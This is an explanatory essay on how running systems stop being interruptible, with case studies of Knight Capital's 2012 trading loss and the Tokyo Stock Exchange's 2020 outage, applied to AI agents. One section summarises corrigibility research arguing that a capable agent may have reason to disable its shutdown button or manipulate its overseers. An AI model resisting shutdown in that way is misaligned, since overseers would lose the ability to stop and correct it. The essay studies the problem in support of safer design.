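# How systems built to be interruptible stop being interruptible, and what this means for AI agents

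## What it takes to stop a running system

A system is interruptible if an authorised person or device can halt it in time while it is running and leave it in a safe state. Engineers build interruptibility into machines with buttons and brakes, and into software with commands that pause or end a program. It matters for trading programs, chemical plants, airliners and driverless taxis, and more recently for AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools so that they can take actions as well as produce text. A system can be interruptible when it enters service and lose that property later, even if its stop controls are still in place.

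A lathe is a simple case. It spins a piece of wood or metal against a cutting tool, and the operator can see when something goes wrong, press stop and watch the spindle slow down. According to *Sample RA Lathe*, a specimen risk assessment for British workshops, the machine should come to rest within ten seconds. That is long enough to do damage, because a sleeve caught in the work goes round with it and nobody can pull it free against the lathe's momentum. But the danger is all in one place and ends when the spindle stops.

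Suppose an online shop has a program that pays refunds, with copies running on two hundred servers. Somebody notices that it is paying the wrong people and presses stop. The command has to reach all two hundred copies, some of which are halfway through a payment. Thousands of payment instructions have already gone to the banks, and stopping the program doesn't cancel them. The operator also has no single place to check that everything has stopped.

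### The stop path

The stop path is all the people, tools, networks, credentials and code needed to bring a system to rest after a fault appears. It has five steps: a person or monitoring device detects the fault, someone with the authority decides to stop the system, the command gets through, the process halts, and someone settles what was already under way.

Faults are easy to detect at the lathe, but in software detection can be the longest step, because a wrong refund has the same format as a right one and goes through the same channels. Often the first sign is a total that looks odd. Deciding whether to stop is also slow, because stopping costs money, the alarm may be false, and the engineer who first sees the problem may not have the authority to act on it.

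The stop command then has to get through to the system. For physical machines, the European Union's Machinery Regulation sets requirements for this. Controls must generally be outside the danger zone, where an operator can use them "without hesitation or loss of time". Stop controls must take priority over start controls. Where a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for the stop controls, so a person at any position can still halt the machine. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode. Software engineers can't assume any of this, because stopping a program usually requires a network connection, a login and a tool that still responds.

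Stopping also takes time, because a machine keeps moving after it is switched off. Woodworking machines can take up to two minutes to run down, according to *Safety in the woodworking industry* (2018) by HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace-safety regulator. The regulator normally expects a machine with a brake to stop in ten seconds. Older four-sided planing machines can take five minutes. As an indication of the consequences, the British regulator reports in HSE's *Frequently asked questions* that about half of all accidents on these machines happened because people approached the cutters. Of 125 investigated accidents, only 17 involved a job that required reaching the cutters while the machine was running.

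The lathe operator hardly has to think about the last step, settling. For machines that work together, the European Union requires stop controls that can also halt related equipment whose continued running may be dangerous. In software, what a stopped system leaves behind is harder to find. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an operator retiring an AI agent has to revoke credentials, terminate background tasks and sub-agents (further agents that the first one started), and release cloud resources. The paper leaves the method to future work. An operator who halts an agent in a hurry has to do much the same things in less time.

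The five steps work in series, so the whole path fails if any step fails. If each step works 99 times in 100 and failures are independent, the path works about 95 times in 100. Independence is doubtful, though, because a single network outage can cut off monitoring, lock out the engineer and block the command at once.

### Rate times latency

Stop latency is the time from the start of a fault to the end of its effects, including detection and decision. For a system that acts at a steady rate,

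actions taken after a fault = action rate × stop latency.

In this example, the refund program makes 10 payments a second, and all of them are wrong once the fault begins. The five steps together take three minutes. The shop's engineers then make the program ten times faster and change nothing else.

| Step | Time | Wrong refunds at 10 a second | Wrong refunds at 100 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | 50 s | 500 | 5,000 |
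| Decide to stop | 90 s | 900 | 9,000 |
| Get the command through | 10 s | 100 | 1,000 |
| Halt the process | 10 s | 100 | 1,000 |
| Settle what is under way | 20 s | 200 | 2,000 |
| Total | 180 s | 1,800 | 18,000 |

The shop has the same stop button and the same staff, who are as quick as before, but a fault that used to lead to 1,800 wrong refunds now leads to 18,000. To get back to the old figure, the shop would have to cut the whole path from 180 seconds to 18. That is hardly enough time for a person to read an alert and open the right tool, so the shop would have to automate some of the steps. A better button would barely help, because only 20 of the 180 seconds go on what most people would call stopping, which is getting the command through and halting the process.

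Faults may also show up sooner in a faster system. If the alarm goes off after 500 wrong refunds rather than after 50 seconds, then at the higher speed it goes off after five seconds and the total drops to 13,500. That is still seven and a half times the old figure, because people take as long as before to decide. The rate may also change during the fault. A program that retries failed payments can speed up as things go wrong, so one has to add up the rate over time instead of multiplying as in the simple formula.

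The identity also counts actions without measuring how much harm each one does. A single command that deletes a database can do more harm than 18,000 small refunds, and no stop latency is short enough to prevent it. The engineers could instead cap the sum that the program may pay out before a person renews its allowance. A cap limits the damage however slowly the staff respond, but it sacrifices some of the speed the engineers wanted.

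Factory safety rules use the same multiplication to set how far a light curtain must be from the dangerous point of a press. A light curtain is a sensor that stops the press when a hand breaks a beam. According to the *Machine Guarding eTool* from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, the distance must be greater than the assumed speed of a hand, 63 inches per second, times the stopping time of the press. A press that stops in 0.2 seconds therefore needs its curtain more than 12.6 inches away. A fuller formula from the American National Standards Institute adds the response times of the control system and the sensor to the stopping time, along with an allowance for variation in the brake. It also adds extra distance for how far a hand can reach in before the curtain detects it. Leaving out any of these terms puts the curtain too close. Press designers have an advantage over software engineers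 because hands do not get faster from year to year.

### Safe states, and checks that break

A safe state is the condition in which a halted system does no further harm. According to HSE's *Retrofitting woodworking machine brakes* (2014), British law requires controls that bring work equipment "to a safe condition in a safe manner". Cutting the power does not always achieve this, since a crane, for example, could drop its load. The European Union therefore requires lifting machines to hold their loads during a power failure, and it lets certain circuits stay live after an operator has isolated a machine, for instance to hold parts in place.

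Electrical engineers sort stops into three standard categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* describes. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. The designer has to work out which of these leaves the machine harmless before wiring up the button, and for some systems this is difficult. An airliner in flight has no safe state until it lands. A driverless taxi that halts in the middle of a junction may protect its passengers but endanger other road users. The refund program should probably finish the payments it has begun, since stopping partway through one can leave money withdrawn from one account but not deposited in another.

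Similar reasoning applies when a check breaks. Suppose the program consults a fraud-screening service before each payment, and the service goes down. The check has failed open if payments continue without screening, and failed closed if they stop. The European Union requires interlocking guards on machines to fail closed. When a component of the guard is missing or faulty, the machine must either not start or stop its hazardous functions. This rule is easy to accept where standing still is safe, but a hospital would want a login check to fail open if a crash would otherwise keep staff from opening patient records.

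When a stop mechanism fails, the machine can either keep running or halt, depending on the design. If a stop button works by sending a signal down a cable and the cable breaks, the machine keeps running. A machine can instead be designed to run only while it receives a signal permitting it to, so that losing the signal stops it. European rules require this kind of design for self-propelled rail machinery in mines, which must have a device that stops the vehicle when the driver is no longer in control of it. But every dropped connection then halts the work, which gives people who want to keep a service running a constant reason to weaken the safeguard.

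### Pausing, shutting down, disconnecting and undoing

People use the word "stop" for at least four operations, and confusing them has injured people. Some woodworking machines have an electric brake that uses the same power supply as the motor. Switching the machine off at the isolator, which disconnects it from the mains, also cuts power to the brake, so the cutters keep spinning. HSE reports accidents in which operators then went to adjust the machine, not realising that the cutters were still turning. The right order is to press the emergency stop, wait for the brake to finish, and then isolate the machine. ISO, the international standards body, says that braking, disconnecting and reversing motion can be part of an emergency stop, but its emergency-stop standard does not cover these functions.

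The four differ even more in software. Pausing a program suspends it but keeps its memory and permissions, so it can resume. This is close to a category 2 stop, in which a machine halts but keeps its power. The risk is similar because either can start again, and the European Union requires monitoring of any machine stopped this way. Shutting a program down ends the process and may destroy the only record of which actions it had completed. Cutting its connection, by blocking the network or revoking its credentials, limits what it can do but leaves the process running. It can keep working with whatever it still reaches, or send out a backlog when the connection returns. Order matters here as it does in the workshop, because if an engineer cuts the network first, the shutdown command may not get through.

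Undoing means taking further actions to reverse the earlier ones, often in systems that belong to somebody else. Bengio and colleagues include it in their definition of interruptibility for AI agents, which covers the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, with controls that the agent cannot tamper with. They make whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs responsible for halting it and, when necessary, reverting its effects. One method in their survey, from Google Cloud, is to bundle an agent's actions into chunks that an operator can reverse as a unit. This works for file edits and may work for some payments, but it cannot recall an email that the recipient has read. Because some actions can't be reversed, a good undo function helps with the fifth step of the stop path but doesn't make up for slowness in the other four.

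### Whether a system has a reason to resist

A separate, more theoretical literature deals with whether an agent has an incentive to avoid interruption. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argued that an agent achieves more of almost any goal by staying in operation, so a sufficiently capable agent has reason to disable its shutdown button or manipulate the people who might press it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied how learning can produce a similar bias. In their example, a warehouse robot earns more for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors, but half the time it rains and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. This gives the robot more incentive to stay inside. They proved that some learning methods avoid the bias and that others need only a small change to do so. All this work concerns the agent's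 motives and starts from the assumption that the button works. Soares and colleagues took it as given that people could simply stop the AI systems of 2015. But an agent that has no objection to being stopped will still carry on if the command never arrives. Soares and colleagues did consider a broken shutdown button, which they wanted the agent to repair or at least report.

### How a working stop wears away

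Drift is gradual change in a system through steps that each look reasonable, with a result nobody chose. Researchers have several theories about its causes. It can affect a stop path because the system changes around a button that stays where it was. In the press with the light curtain, for example, if brake wear lengthens the stopping time from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, the curtain should be more than 18.9 inches away, but it is still where the installer bolted it. This is why OSHA describes a device for measuring stopping time that a factory can use periodically as well as at installation. Few people think to time the stop path of software in the same way.

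Four pressures are the main reasons systems stopped being interruptible in the cases from trading, industry, transport and computing. One is speed, which the table of refunds illustrates. The faster a system runs, the more harm it can do during each second it takes to stop. In 2012, an order router at the US trading firm Knight Capital acted faster than its operators could respond.

Engineers add redundancy, or backup components, so that no single failure can halt a service. Redundant systems often use failover, which automatically switches from a failed component to a spare. But the automation may be unable to distinguish a crash from an operator's deliberate shutdown, so it starts the spare in both cases.

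Autonomy creep is the gradual growth of what a system may do without a person's confirmation. It weakens detection and decision, because people stop seeing each action once they no longer have to approve it. Some of it is deliberate policy. Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements for AI agents that have proved reliable, because people cannot approve every step of a long task. Some of it happens while approvals are still formally required, because users get used to the prompts and click through them.

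As a system comes to rely on more parts, the mechanism for stopping it comes to rely on them too. For example, an engineer might move the emergency controls onto the company's standard login, which is tidier and more secure than a separate password. Anything that takes down the login then also disables the emergency controls.

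## Knight Capital, 2012: an order router that outpaced its operators

Knight Capital was a stockbroking firm in Jersey City that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs began buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. It continued for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight's revenue for the previous quarter had been $289 million, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). Seven years earlier, Knight's engineers had accidentally disabled a mechanism in the program that would have prevented this.

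Most of what the public knows about the fault comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) is a settlement written to establish which rules Knight had broken, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a blog post for engineers who run large websites, warns against reading the order as a post-mortem, in which the people closest to an accident explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. The order describes in some detail what Knight's staff did not do, but includes very little about what they saw or believed that morning.

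### Parent orders, child orders and the counter

The program was an order router called SMARS. An order router sits between a broker's other systems and the exchanges. A customer may want to buy more shares than any single exchange has on offer, so the router splits the original request, called the parent order, into smaller child orders. For example, it might split a parent order for 1,000 shares into child orders for 300, 300 and 400 shares at three exchanges.

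The router needs a mechanism to stop it from sending child orders, because an exchange accepts each one as a valid order from the broker and has no way to check whether the customer still wants the shares. In Power Peg, an old function of the router, a counter totaled the shares as exchanges executed child orders, and the router stopped sending orders once the total reached the size of the parent order, which is 1,000 shares in the example. Without the counter, the router would keep buying after the customer had all 1,000.

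The counter was therefore a small automatic stop that ran at the same speed as the trading and didn't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

### How the counter stopped working

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where the router could still call it. In 2005 its engineers wanted the counting function for another application and moved it earlier in the router's sequence of steps, which disconnected it from Power Peg. Nobody retested Power Peg afterwards, presumably because the firm had not used it for two years.

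Kitchen Soap objects that engineers don't rearrange working code without a motive, and that knowing the motive would help explain their confidence in the change. The settlement later mentions the other application, but does not record whether anyone asked what else depended on the counter.

The defect did no harm for seven years. Then the New York Stock Exchange prepared to open its Retail Liquidity Program, which offered small investors better prices, on 1 August 2012. The SEC had approved the programme only on 3 July. Knight wrote new router code for it, which was meant to replace Power Peg. To mark the orders that needed the new code, the engineers reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting sent with each order. A "yes" would therefore run the new function on a server with the new code, but Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

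Reusing the flag was safe only if every server switched to the new code. Knight began installing that code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. Engineers often do this to expose faults on a small part of the system first, but here it probably gave no protection, because orders for the new programme did not arrive until the programme opened. A Knight technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) attributes the omission to a deployment script that failed silently when its connection dropped. The SEC found only that the technician did not copy the code, so the script failure is unconfirmed.

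People disagree about which failure mattered most. *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a jrvarma.in blog post from the week of the settlement, ranks the untested 2005 change as the biggest failure and the lack of a second technician as perhaps the least serious. The SEC pointed out that a simple double-check of the deployment could have prevented the event. Both views can be right, because a double-check was the easiest way to avoid this accident, but Knight would still have had a habit of keeping untested code on live servers, and reusing another flag could have activated a different piece of it.

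### Reused flags and dead code

Power Peg was dead code, left in a program after its purpose had ended. Software companies now produce a lot of dead code, partly because flags have become a standard tool. A company hides a new feature behind a flag, turns it on for a few users and turns it off again if something breaks. Many flags serve as kill switches, which disable a function immediately without a new software release. Once the feature becomes permanent, the flag and the old code behind it are no longer needed, but someone has to take the time to remove them.

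*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) cites Knight's loss as a reason to worry about feature flags. It counts over 56,000 flags at DoorDash, a US delivery company. In May 2026, 1,659 of them were stale, meaning that the code still referred to them but nobody had changed them for 90 days. DoorDash's engineers create about 2,300 new flags a month, and the company estimates that removing a flag by hand takes an hour or two.

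Chandratre and Datar built a system of AI agents to remove old flags and the dead code associated with them. Engineers accepted 45 of 50 removals, 14 of them after minor revisions. Removals took an average of 14 minutes and cost an average of $4.79. In the five failures, the agents deleted most of the dead code but missed one or two links in a long chain of function calls. They found no bugs in any of the 50 and describe the system's limit as completeness, not correctness. That distinction is less reassuring after Knight, because the trouble on the eighth server was also an incomplete removal. At DoorDash, however, a person confirms the intended value of each flag beforehand and reviews the change afterwards, which is more checking than Knight's deployment got.

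*Automatic Quality Assurance and Release* (2018), the report of a computer science seminar, suggests a simpler safeguard, a tool that issues a warning when someone turns on a flag whose code has not changed recently. At Knight, the tool would have had to check each server separately, because the code behind the flag was a few days old on seven servers and years old only on the eighth.

### The first minutes

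The first signs of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending automated e-mails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of Knight's staff before the market opened at 9:30. The e-mails concerned orders for pre-market trading, separate from the ones that later caused the loss. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and the SEC found that staff generally did not review them when they came in.

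Kitchen Soap replies that every outage has warning signs like these, and that engineers everywhere receive more automated messages than they can take seriously. That is a fair defence of the people on the mailing list, but it also means that Knight had no working detection before the market opened, because messages that nobody is assigned to read cannot prompt anyone to stop the system.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and rapidly sent child orders without limit. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but this information never reached the router.

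Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening. The exchange contacted Knight "within minutes", its chief executive told investors, according to *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced). A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) puts the first call at about 9:35. Detection therefore took perhaps five of the 45 minutes, and staff seem to have spent most of the rest finding out what was wrong.

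Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, displayed positions only after the trades had gone through. It raised no alerts and did not show each account's limits, so the person watching it had to know them. In heavy trading it fell behind, and its reports that morning were inaccurate. The positions were also accumulating in the 33 Account, a holding account for unmatched trades from several sources. Staff could see that the account was growing but could not quickly tell which system was responsible. They looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*.

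Knight's technology team tried to diagnose and repair the router while it was trading, rather than stopping it first as a lathe operator would. The SEC concluded that the team had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and Knight had given them none. SMARS accounted for roughly one per cent of all trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting it would have left genuine customers waiting. Without a rule agreed in advance, someone had to weigh that known disruption against a loss whose size PMON could not show correctly.

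It is unclear whether Knight had a single control that could shut off the router. Traders who spoke to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues were baffled by the delay, because firms like theirs normally had a kill switch. Accounts also differ on whether Knight or the exchange stopped the trading. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) reports that Knight disabled the faulty program by 10:15. According to a press report quoted by Slashdot, the exchange called Knight several times and then decided to shut the firm off.

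### A rollback that spread the fault

One attempted repair made things worse. The trouble had begun on the first day Knight used its new code, so staff uninstalled the code from the seven servers that had it. Engineers call this a rollback, a return to the last version that worked.

Those seven servers had been working properly until Knight removed the new code. Orders with the flag set to "yes" were still arriving, and they now triggered Power Peg on these servers too. If the orders were split equally among the eight servers, the share that triggered the fault rose from one in eight to all of them.

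The rollback restored code that had run for years without trouble because no order switched Power Peg on. On 1 August, orders carried a flag that did, and removing the new code did not change those orders. To return fully to the previous state, Knight would also have had to clear the flag or refuse the orders that carried it.

The staff's decision to roll back was understandable. As Kitchen Soap points out, most engineers would try returning to the last working version soon after a deployment goes wrong. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how software teams respond to incidents, calls rollback a natural but blunt tool. Rollback was part of the remedy in five of the incidents studied, while teams deployed a fix in seven. In one case the responders decided against a rollback because they could not see how the latest change could have caused the problem. They later regretted that decision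 because a rollback would have worked.

Anyone who knew the cause of Knight's problem could easily have fixed it by installing the new code on the eighth server or switching that server off. Disconnecting the router was safer for people who did not know the cause, because it would have worked whichever version of the code was at fault.

### The arithmetic

From 212 parent orders, all of them small retail orders, the router obtained over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is almost 19,000 executions for each parent order. Forty-five minutes is 2,700 seconds, so

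4,000,000 executions ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ 1,500 executions a second

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10 million a minute.

By this estimate, stopping the router after five minutes, around when the exchange first called, would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

The even spread is only an illustration. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared that morning's trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12 per cent above average in the first minute and 116 per cent above by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at six times the usual level, and was close to normal by 10:15. These figures include everyone's trades, but they suggest that Knight's router did much less in the first few minutes than the average implies. If so, an early stop would have saved even more than the simple sum indicates. The SEC did not give a time for the rollback, so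 its findings don't show how much of the rise came from the seven extra servers.

Knight lost money because its own trading moved prices against it and because it then had to close the positions it had built up, not because each trade lost money in itself. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74, it had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the trading, and the price moved by more than ten per cent. According to Fortune, other firms' trading programs reacted to the burst of activity and joined in.

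Settling, the last step of the stop path, therefore continued after the router had stopped. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the unwanted shares at a discount, so the final loss depended partly on the terms Knight could get. Bloomberg News reported that the exchange reviewed trades in 140 stocks and cancelled only those in the six stocks whose price had moved 30 per cent or more from the opening. Knight at first put its loss at $440 million. Wagner (2012) reported in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* that by October Knight had raised the figure to $461.1 million and added a $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position.

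### What had eroded and what Knight had never built

Knight did have controls on its trading. The table lists the main ones that the SEC examined, along with two that were missing.

| Control | On 1 August 2012 | Origin of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Counter in Power Peg | Did not work | Eroded: engineers disabled it in 2005 |
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | Had no view of the child orders | Never covered the router's output |
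| Cap on how far an order's price could stray from the market | Did not apply to the 212 orders, which came in before the open | Never covered such orders |
| $2 million limit on the 33 Account | Did not block any orders | Never linked to order entry |
| PMON | Showed positions late and inaccurately | Never able to block orders |
| Comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Did not exist | Never built |
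| Automatic cut-off at a firm-wide limit | Did not exist | Never built |

The counter was the only working stop that Knight had lost, and the other gaps had been there all along. This makes Knight a mixed case of drift. The loss of the counter fits the definition well, since each step looked reasonable and nobody chose the result. The missing cut-off was a matter of design, and without it, the removal of one counter led to a financial loss that threatened the firm. Knight evidently knew how to build a cut-off, since the SEC mentions in a footnote that Knight's systems automatically shut down trading for certain strategies of one trading group when losses passed a limit.

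A simple cut-off could have worked. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit on the 33 Account. If they had built up at an even pace, the router would have passed that limit in under a second.

jrvarma.in disputes part of this criticism. The post argues that code which receives its input only from other code would not normally repeat the checks, just as a program does not ask for the customer's password again in every routine. That is a good argument about inputs. The 212 parent orders were valid, however, and another password check would have passed them too. The fault was in what the router did with them, so only a check on its output could have caught it.

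### A rule, and reviews that passed

Such checks were already a legal requirement. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that trade directly on exchanges. The rule was aimed in large part at brokers who let customers send orders straight to an exchange without screening, but it also covers a broker's own systems. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) contains an example close to what happened at Knight. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to detect the problem, the program will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC concluded that controls had to act before an order reached the market.

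The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take the firm past a pre-set limit on its capital. The controls must also be reasonably designed to reject erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders of abnormal price or size, whether singly or over a short period. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule relies on limits, much like the cap on what the refund program may pay out, and does not mention a kill switch, which European rules later required of trading firms. SEC staff explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that these checks must be automated wherever an electronic system helps to execute a trade, since errors in automated processes "can rapidly compound".

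Knight's compliance department assessed the firm before the rule's first deadline, in July 2011, and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, the assessment consisted largely of listing Knight's existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. This method could not identify missing controls. PMON passed because it showed positions to a person, as designed. The reviewers did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order.

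Later reviews had the same weakness. Staff disagreed about whether some written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that the controls existed. Reviewers spent much of their effort correcting the firm's incomplete description of its own systems, which omitted one trading desk until July 2012. None of the reviews covered unused code on live servers. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, believing he was certifying that Knight complied.

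Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one desk mistakenly kept using made-up data from a weekend disaster-recovery test to generate live price quotes on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by restricting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after any trade, and adding a check of the test data to a checklist. These repairs were sensible, and the second was an automatic stop of the kind the router lacked, but they applied only to the system that had failed. Knight did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders with nothing to block them.

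Kitchen Soap argues that the SEC's criticisms rely on hindsight, because phrases such as "reasonably designed" mean little until something goes wrong, and Knight's people had believed their controls were adequate. This objection is persuasive where the SEC criticises the quality of a procedure, but weaker for the capital limit, because anyone could have established on an ordinary day in 2011 that PMON could not reject an order.

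The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013) and to hire an outside consultant to review its controls, including those for code deployment, order routers, the link between firm-wide limits and order entry, and incident response. By then Knight was no longer an independent company. Five days after the accident, investors had put in $400 million in return for most of the firm, and in July 2013 it merged with one of them, the automated trading company Getco.

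## The Tokyo Stock Exchange and Facebook: controls that needed the part that had failed

Unlike Knight, which had no automatic cut-off for its order router, the Tokyo Stock Exchange had three ways to halt trading. On the morning of 1 October 2020 none of them worked, because all three needed a disk that had just failed. Staff kept the market shut by cutting the network connection to brokers, and it stayed shut all day. A year later, a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres, and engineers could not quickly undo it because their tools depended on the network it had taken down.

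Both organisations had a circular dependency, which means that the tool for dealing with a component's failure depends on that same component. A spare key locked inside the house is an example. Circular dependencies are hard to notice because the tool works whenever the component does.

### Three halts and one disk

The exchange trades shares on arrowhead, a cluster of several hundred servers that Fujitsu developed and maintains. Some servers take in orders from brokers, some match buyers with sellers, and others send out prices. The servers hold orders in memory for speed, and in 2020 they could respond to an order in 200 microseconds. A shared disk device held files that many servers used but that rarely changed, such as user information. The designers put as many shared files there as they could, because a single copy is efficient and keeps the servers' data consistent.

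The fullest account of the failure is Japan Exchange Group's *Investigation Report* (2020), written by four outside directors of the group, which owns the exchange. They relied on the two companies for the sequence of events and focused on judging the causes and the response.

The disk device had two units, and each was meant to take over within 30 seconds if the other failed. At 7:04 a.m. a memory card in the first unit failed. The second unit did not take over, so the whole device became unusable. At first, staff could log in at some terminals but not at others, and the diagnostic tools ran for a long time without producing a result. At 7:55 Fujitsu reported that the first unit's control mechanism had broken down.

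Arrowhead began accepting orders at 8:00 as usual. By then none of the terminals for supervising trading worked, and the exchange was not sending out price data properly. Staff gave themselves until 8:30 to fix this. When they could not, they announced at 8:36 that trading would not start at 9:00.

They then had to carry out the decision. Staff normally halt trading in particular shares from one screen and in the whole market from another, but both screens needed the disk. The engineers had built an emergency halt for when neither screen was available. It ran as a separate job, but it read the list of shares to halt from a file on the same disk. The directors concluded that the emergency halt should have worked in any situation, and that its designers had not thought enough about how losing the disk would affect it.

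The emergency halt had already influenced the decision to accept orders from 8:00. Refusing them would have left the exchange with far less to untangle later. The directors did not blame staff for accepting them, partly because staff believed that this was harmless as long as they could still halt trading. Staff did not find out that they couldn't until they tried the emergency halt, between about 8:30 and 8:40. A broken stop control can do more harm than having none, because people take risks when they trust it.

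### Cutting the connection while the process runs on

At 8:54, six minutes before the market was due to open, engineers cut off the load balancer, the device that spreads brokers' traffic across arrowhead's servers. Brokers could no longer send orders or receive replies. This was 18 minutes after the announcement. If the disk had failed mid-morning, the exchange would presumably have spent those 18 minutes running a live market it could not supervise.

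The market had stopped for brokers, but arrowhead was still running. It held the orders brokers had sent since 8:00, and at 9:00 its trading servers began matching them. Notices of the resulting trades piled up undelivered. The engineers had prioritized cutting off the brokers, so they disconnected the outgoing price feed slightly late. For about a minute after 9:00, the feed carried data from trades the exchange had meant to prevent. At 9:11 the exchange declared those trades invalid.

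At 9:26 engineers finally forced the second disk unit to take over, and the normal controls came back. The market had missed less than half an hour of trading, but the exchange could not find an acceptable way to reopen it.

One option was to reconnect the brokers. Arrowhead would then have sent out all the stored notices, because it had no normal function for cancelling them. Brokers' systems would have recorded trades that the exchange had already declared invalid, and some would have adjusted customers' balances to match. Investors who saw the trades might have made decisions based on them. Prices inside arrowhead had also moved.

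The other option was to reboot arrowhead, which would have erased the orders, the trades and the price changes. But a broker's system marks each order as sent, and normally cannot send it again until the exchange returns a notice that the order has expired. After a reboot, arrowhead would have had no record of the orders, so it would not have sent these notices. The exchange asked brokers whether they could work around this. Those that could were all overseas firms and made up about 38 per cent of trading by value, below the 50 per cent required by the contingency plan. The online brokers it asked, which serve many small investors, said they could not. The exchange had never tried to reopen after a reboot, even in its test environment. At 11:45 it closed the market for the day.

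The directors named the network cut as the direct cause of the lost day. The disk was back 26 minutes after the scheduled opening, and an ordinary halt would have kept the orders waiting, unmatched, for a late start. The cut was still reasonable at 8:54, since it prevented people from trading without proper price data and nothing better was available. But it isolated the matching process without stopping it. The process kept matching orders until none were left to match, which made reopening impractical.

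Jiji Press' *個人投資家、機会損失に怒り システム障害「再発許されぬ」* (2020) gives an estimate of more than 2 trillion yen in lost trading opportunities. That figure is the value of trading that did not take place, so it is not comparable with Knight's loss. The exchange's chief executive stepped down two months later over the full-day halt, which Umekawa (2020), reporting for Reuters, called unprecedented.

### A setting, a manual and the wrong test

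A setting that had been right ten years earlier kept the second disk unit from taking over. The two units sent each other regular signals, or heartbeats. If one unit's heartbeats stopped, the other would take over after 15 seconds. A failing unit could also send a panic message. With the "On Panic" setting on, the other unit would take over as soon as it received this message.

The exchange kept the setting off. Its engineers believed the second unit would then ignore the panic message but still take over 15 seconds after the heartbeats stopped. That was correct for the first version of arrowhead. In later versions of the disk device, a panic message that arrived while the setting was off also cancelled the 15-second takeover. On 1 October the failing unit sent its panic message before its heartbeats stopped, so neither kind of takeover happened.

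Japan Exchange Group's *NAS設定値について* (2020), a one-page supplement on the disk settings, sets out the history.

| Version of arrowhead | Default setting | Exchange's setting | Actual result of "off" after this kind of fault | Result according to the manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (January 2010) | Off | Off | Takeover after 15 seconds | Takeover after 15 seconds |
| Second (September 2015) | On | Off | No takeover | Takeover after 15 seconds |
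| Third (November 2019) | On | Off | No takeover | Takeover after 15 seconds |

Knight's engineers had reused a flag that meant different things on different servers. In Tokyo the setting kept its value while its meaning changed.

Several people could have caught this, but each had reason to think somebody else had. The device came from a supplier that the directors call Company A, and Fujitsu resold it under its own name. When Company A changed what "off" did, it also changed the default to "on" and assumed that ordinary customers would keep it. It recorded the new default in its specification, but not what "off" now did. Fujitsu based its manual on that specification. It tested the default setting on real equipment but checked "off" only on paper, believing Company A had tested every setting. The exchange checked its settings against Fujitsu's manual, and they matched. Fujitsu received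 a revised manual in November 2019, the month the third version of arrowhead went live, but did not notice what the revision meant for the exchange.

The exchange and Fujitsu also tested the takeover before that launch. Japan Exchange Group's *Internal Structure of Shared Disk Device* (2020) explains that they turned off heartbeat monitoring between the two units and confirmed that the second one took over. The test involved no panic message, so it used the one route that still worked. The exchange had focused on whether trading would continue after a takeover, and considered Fujitsu responsible for the manual's accuracy. The fault was a latent failure, meaning one in a standby device that stays hidden until somebody tests the device properly or needs it. It had been there for about five years, through two generations of hardware.

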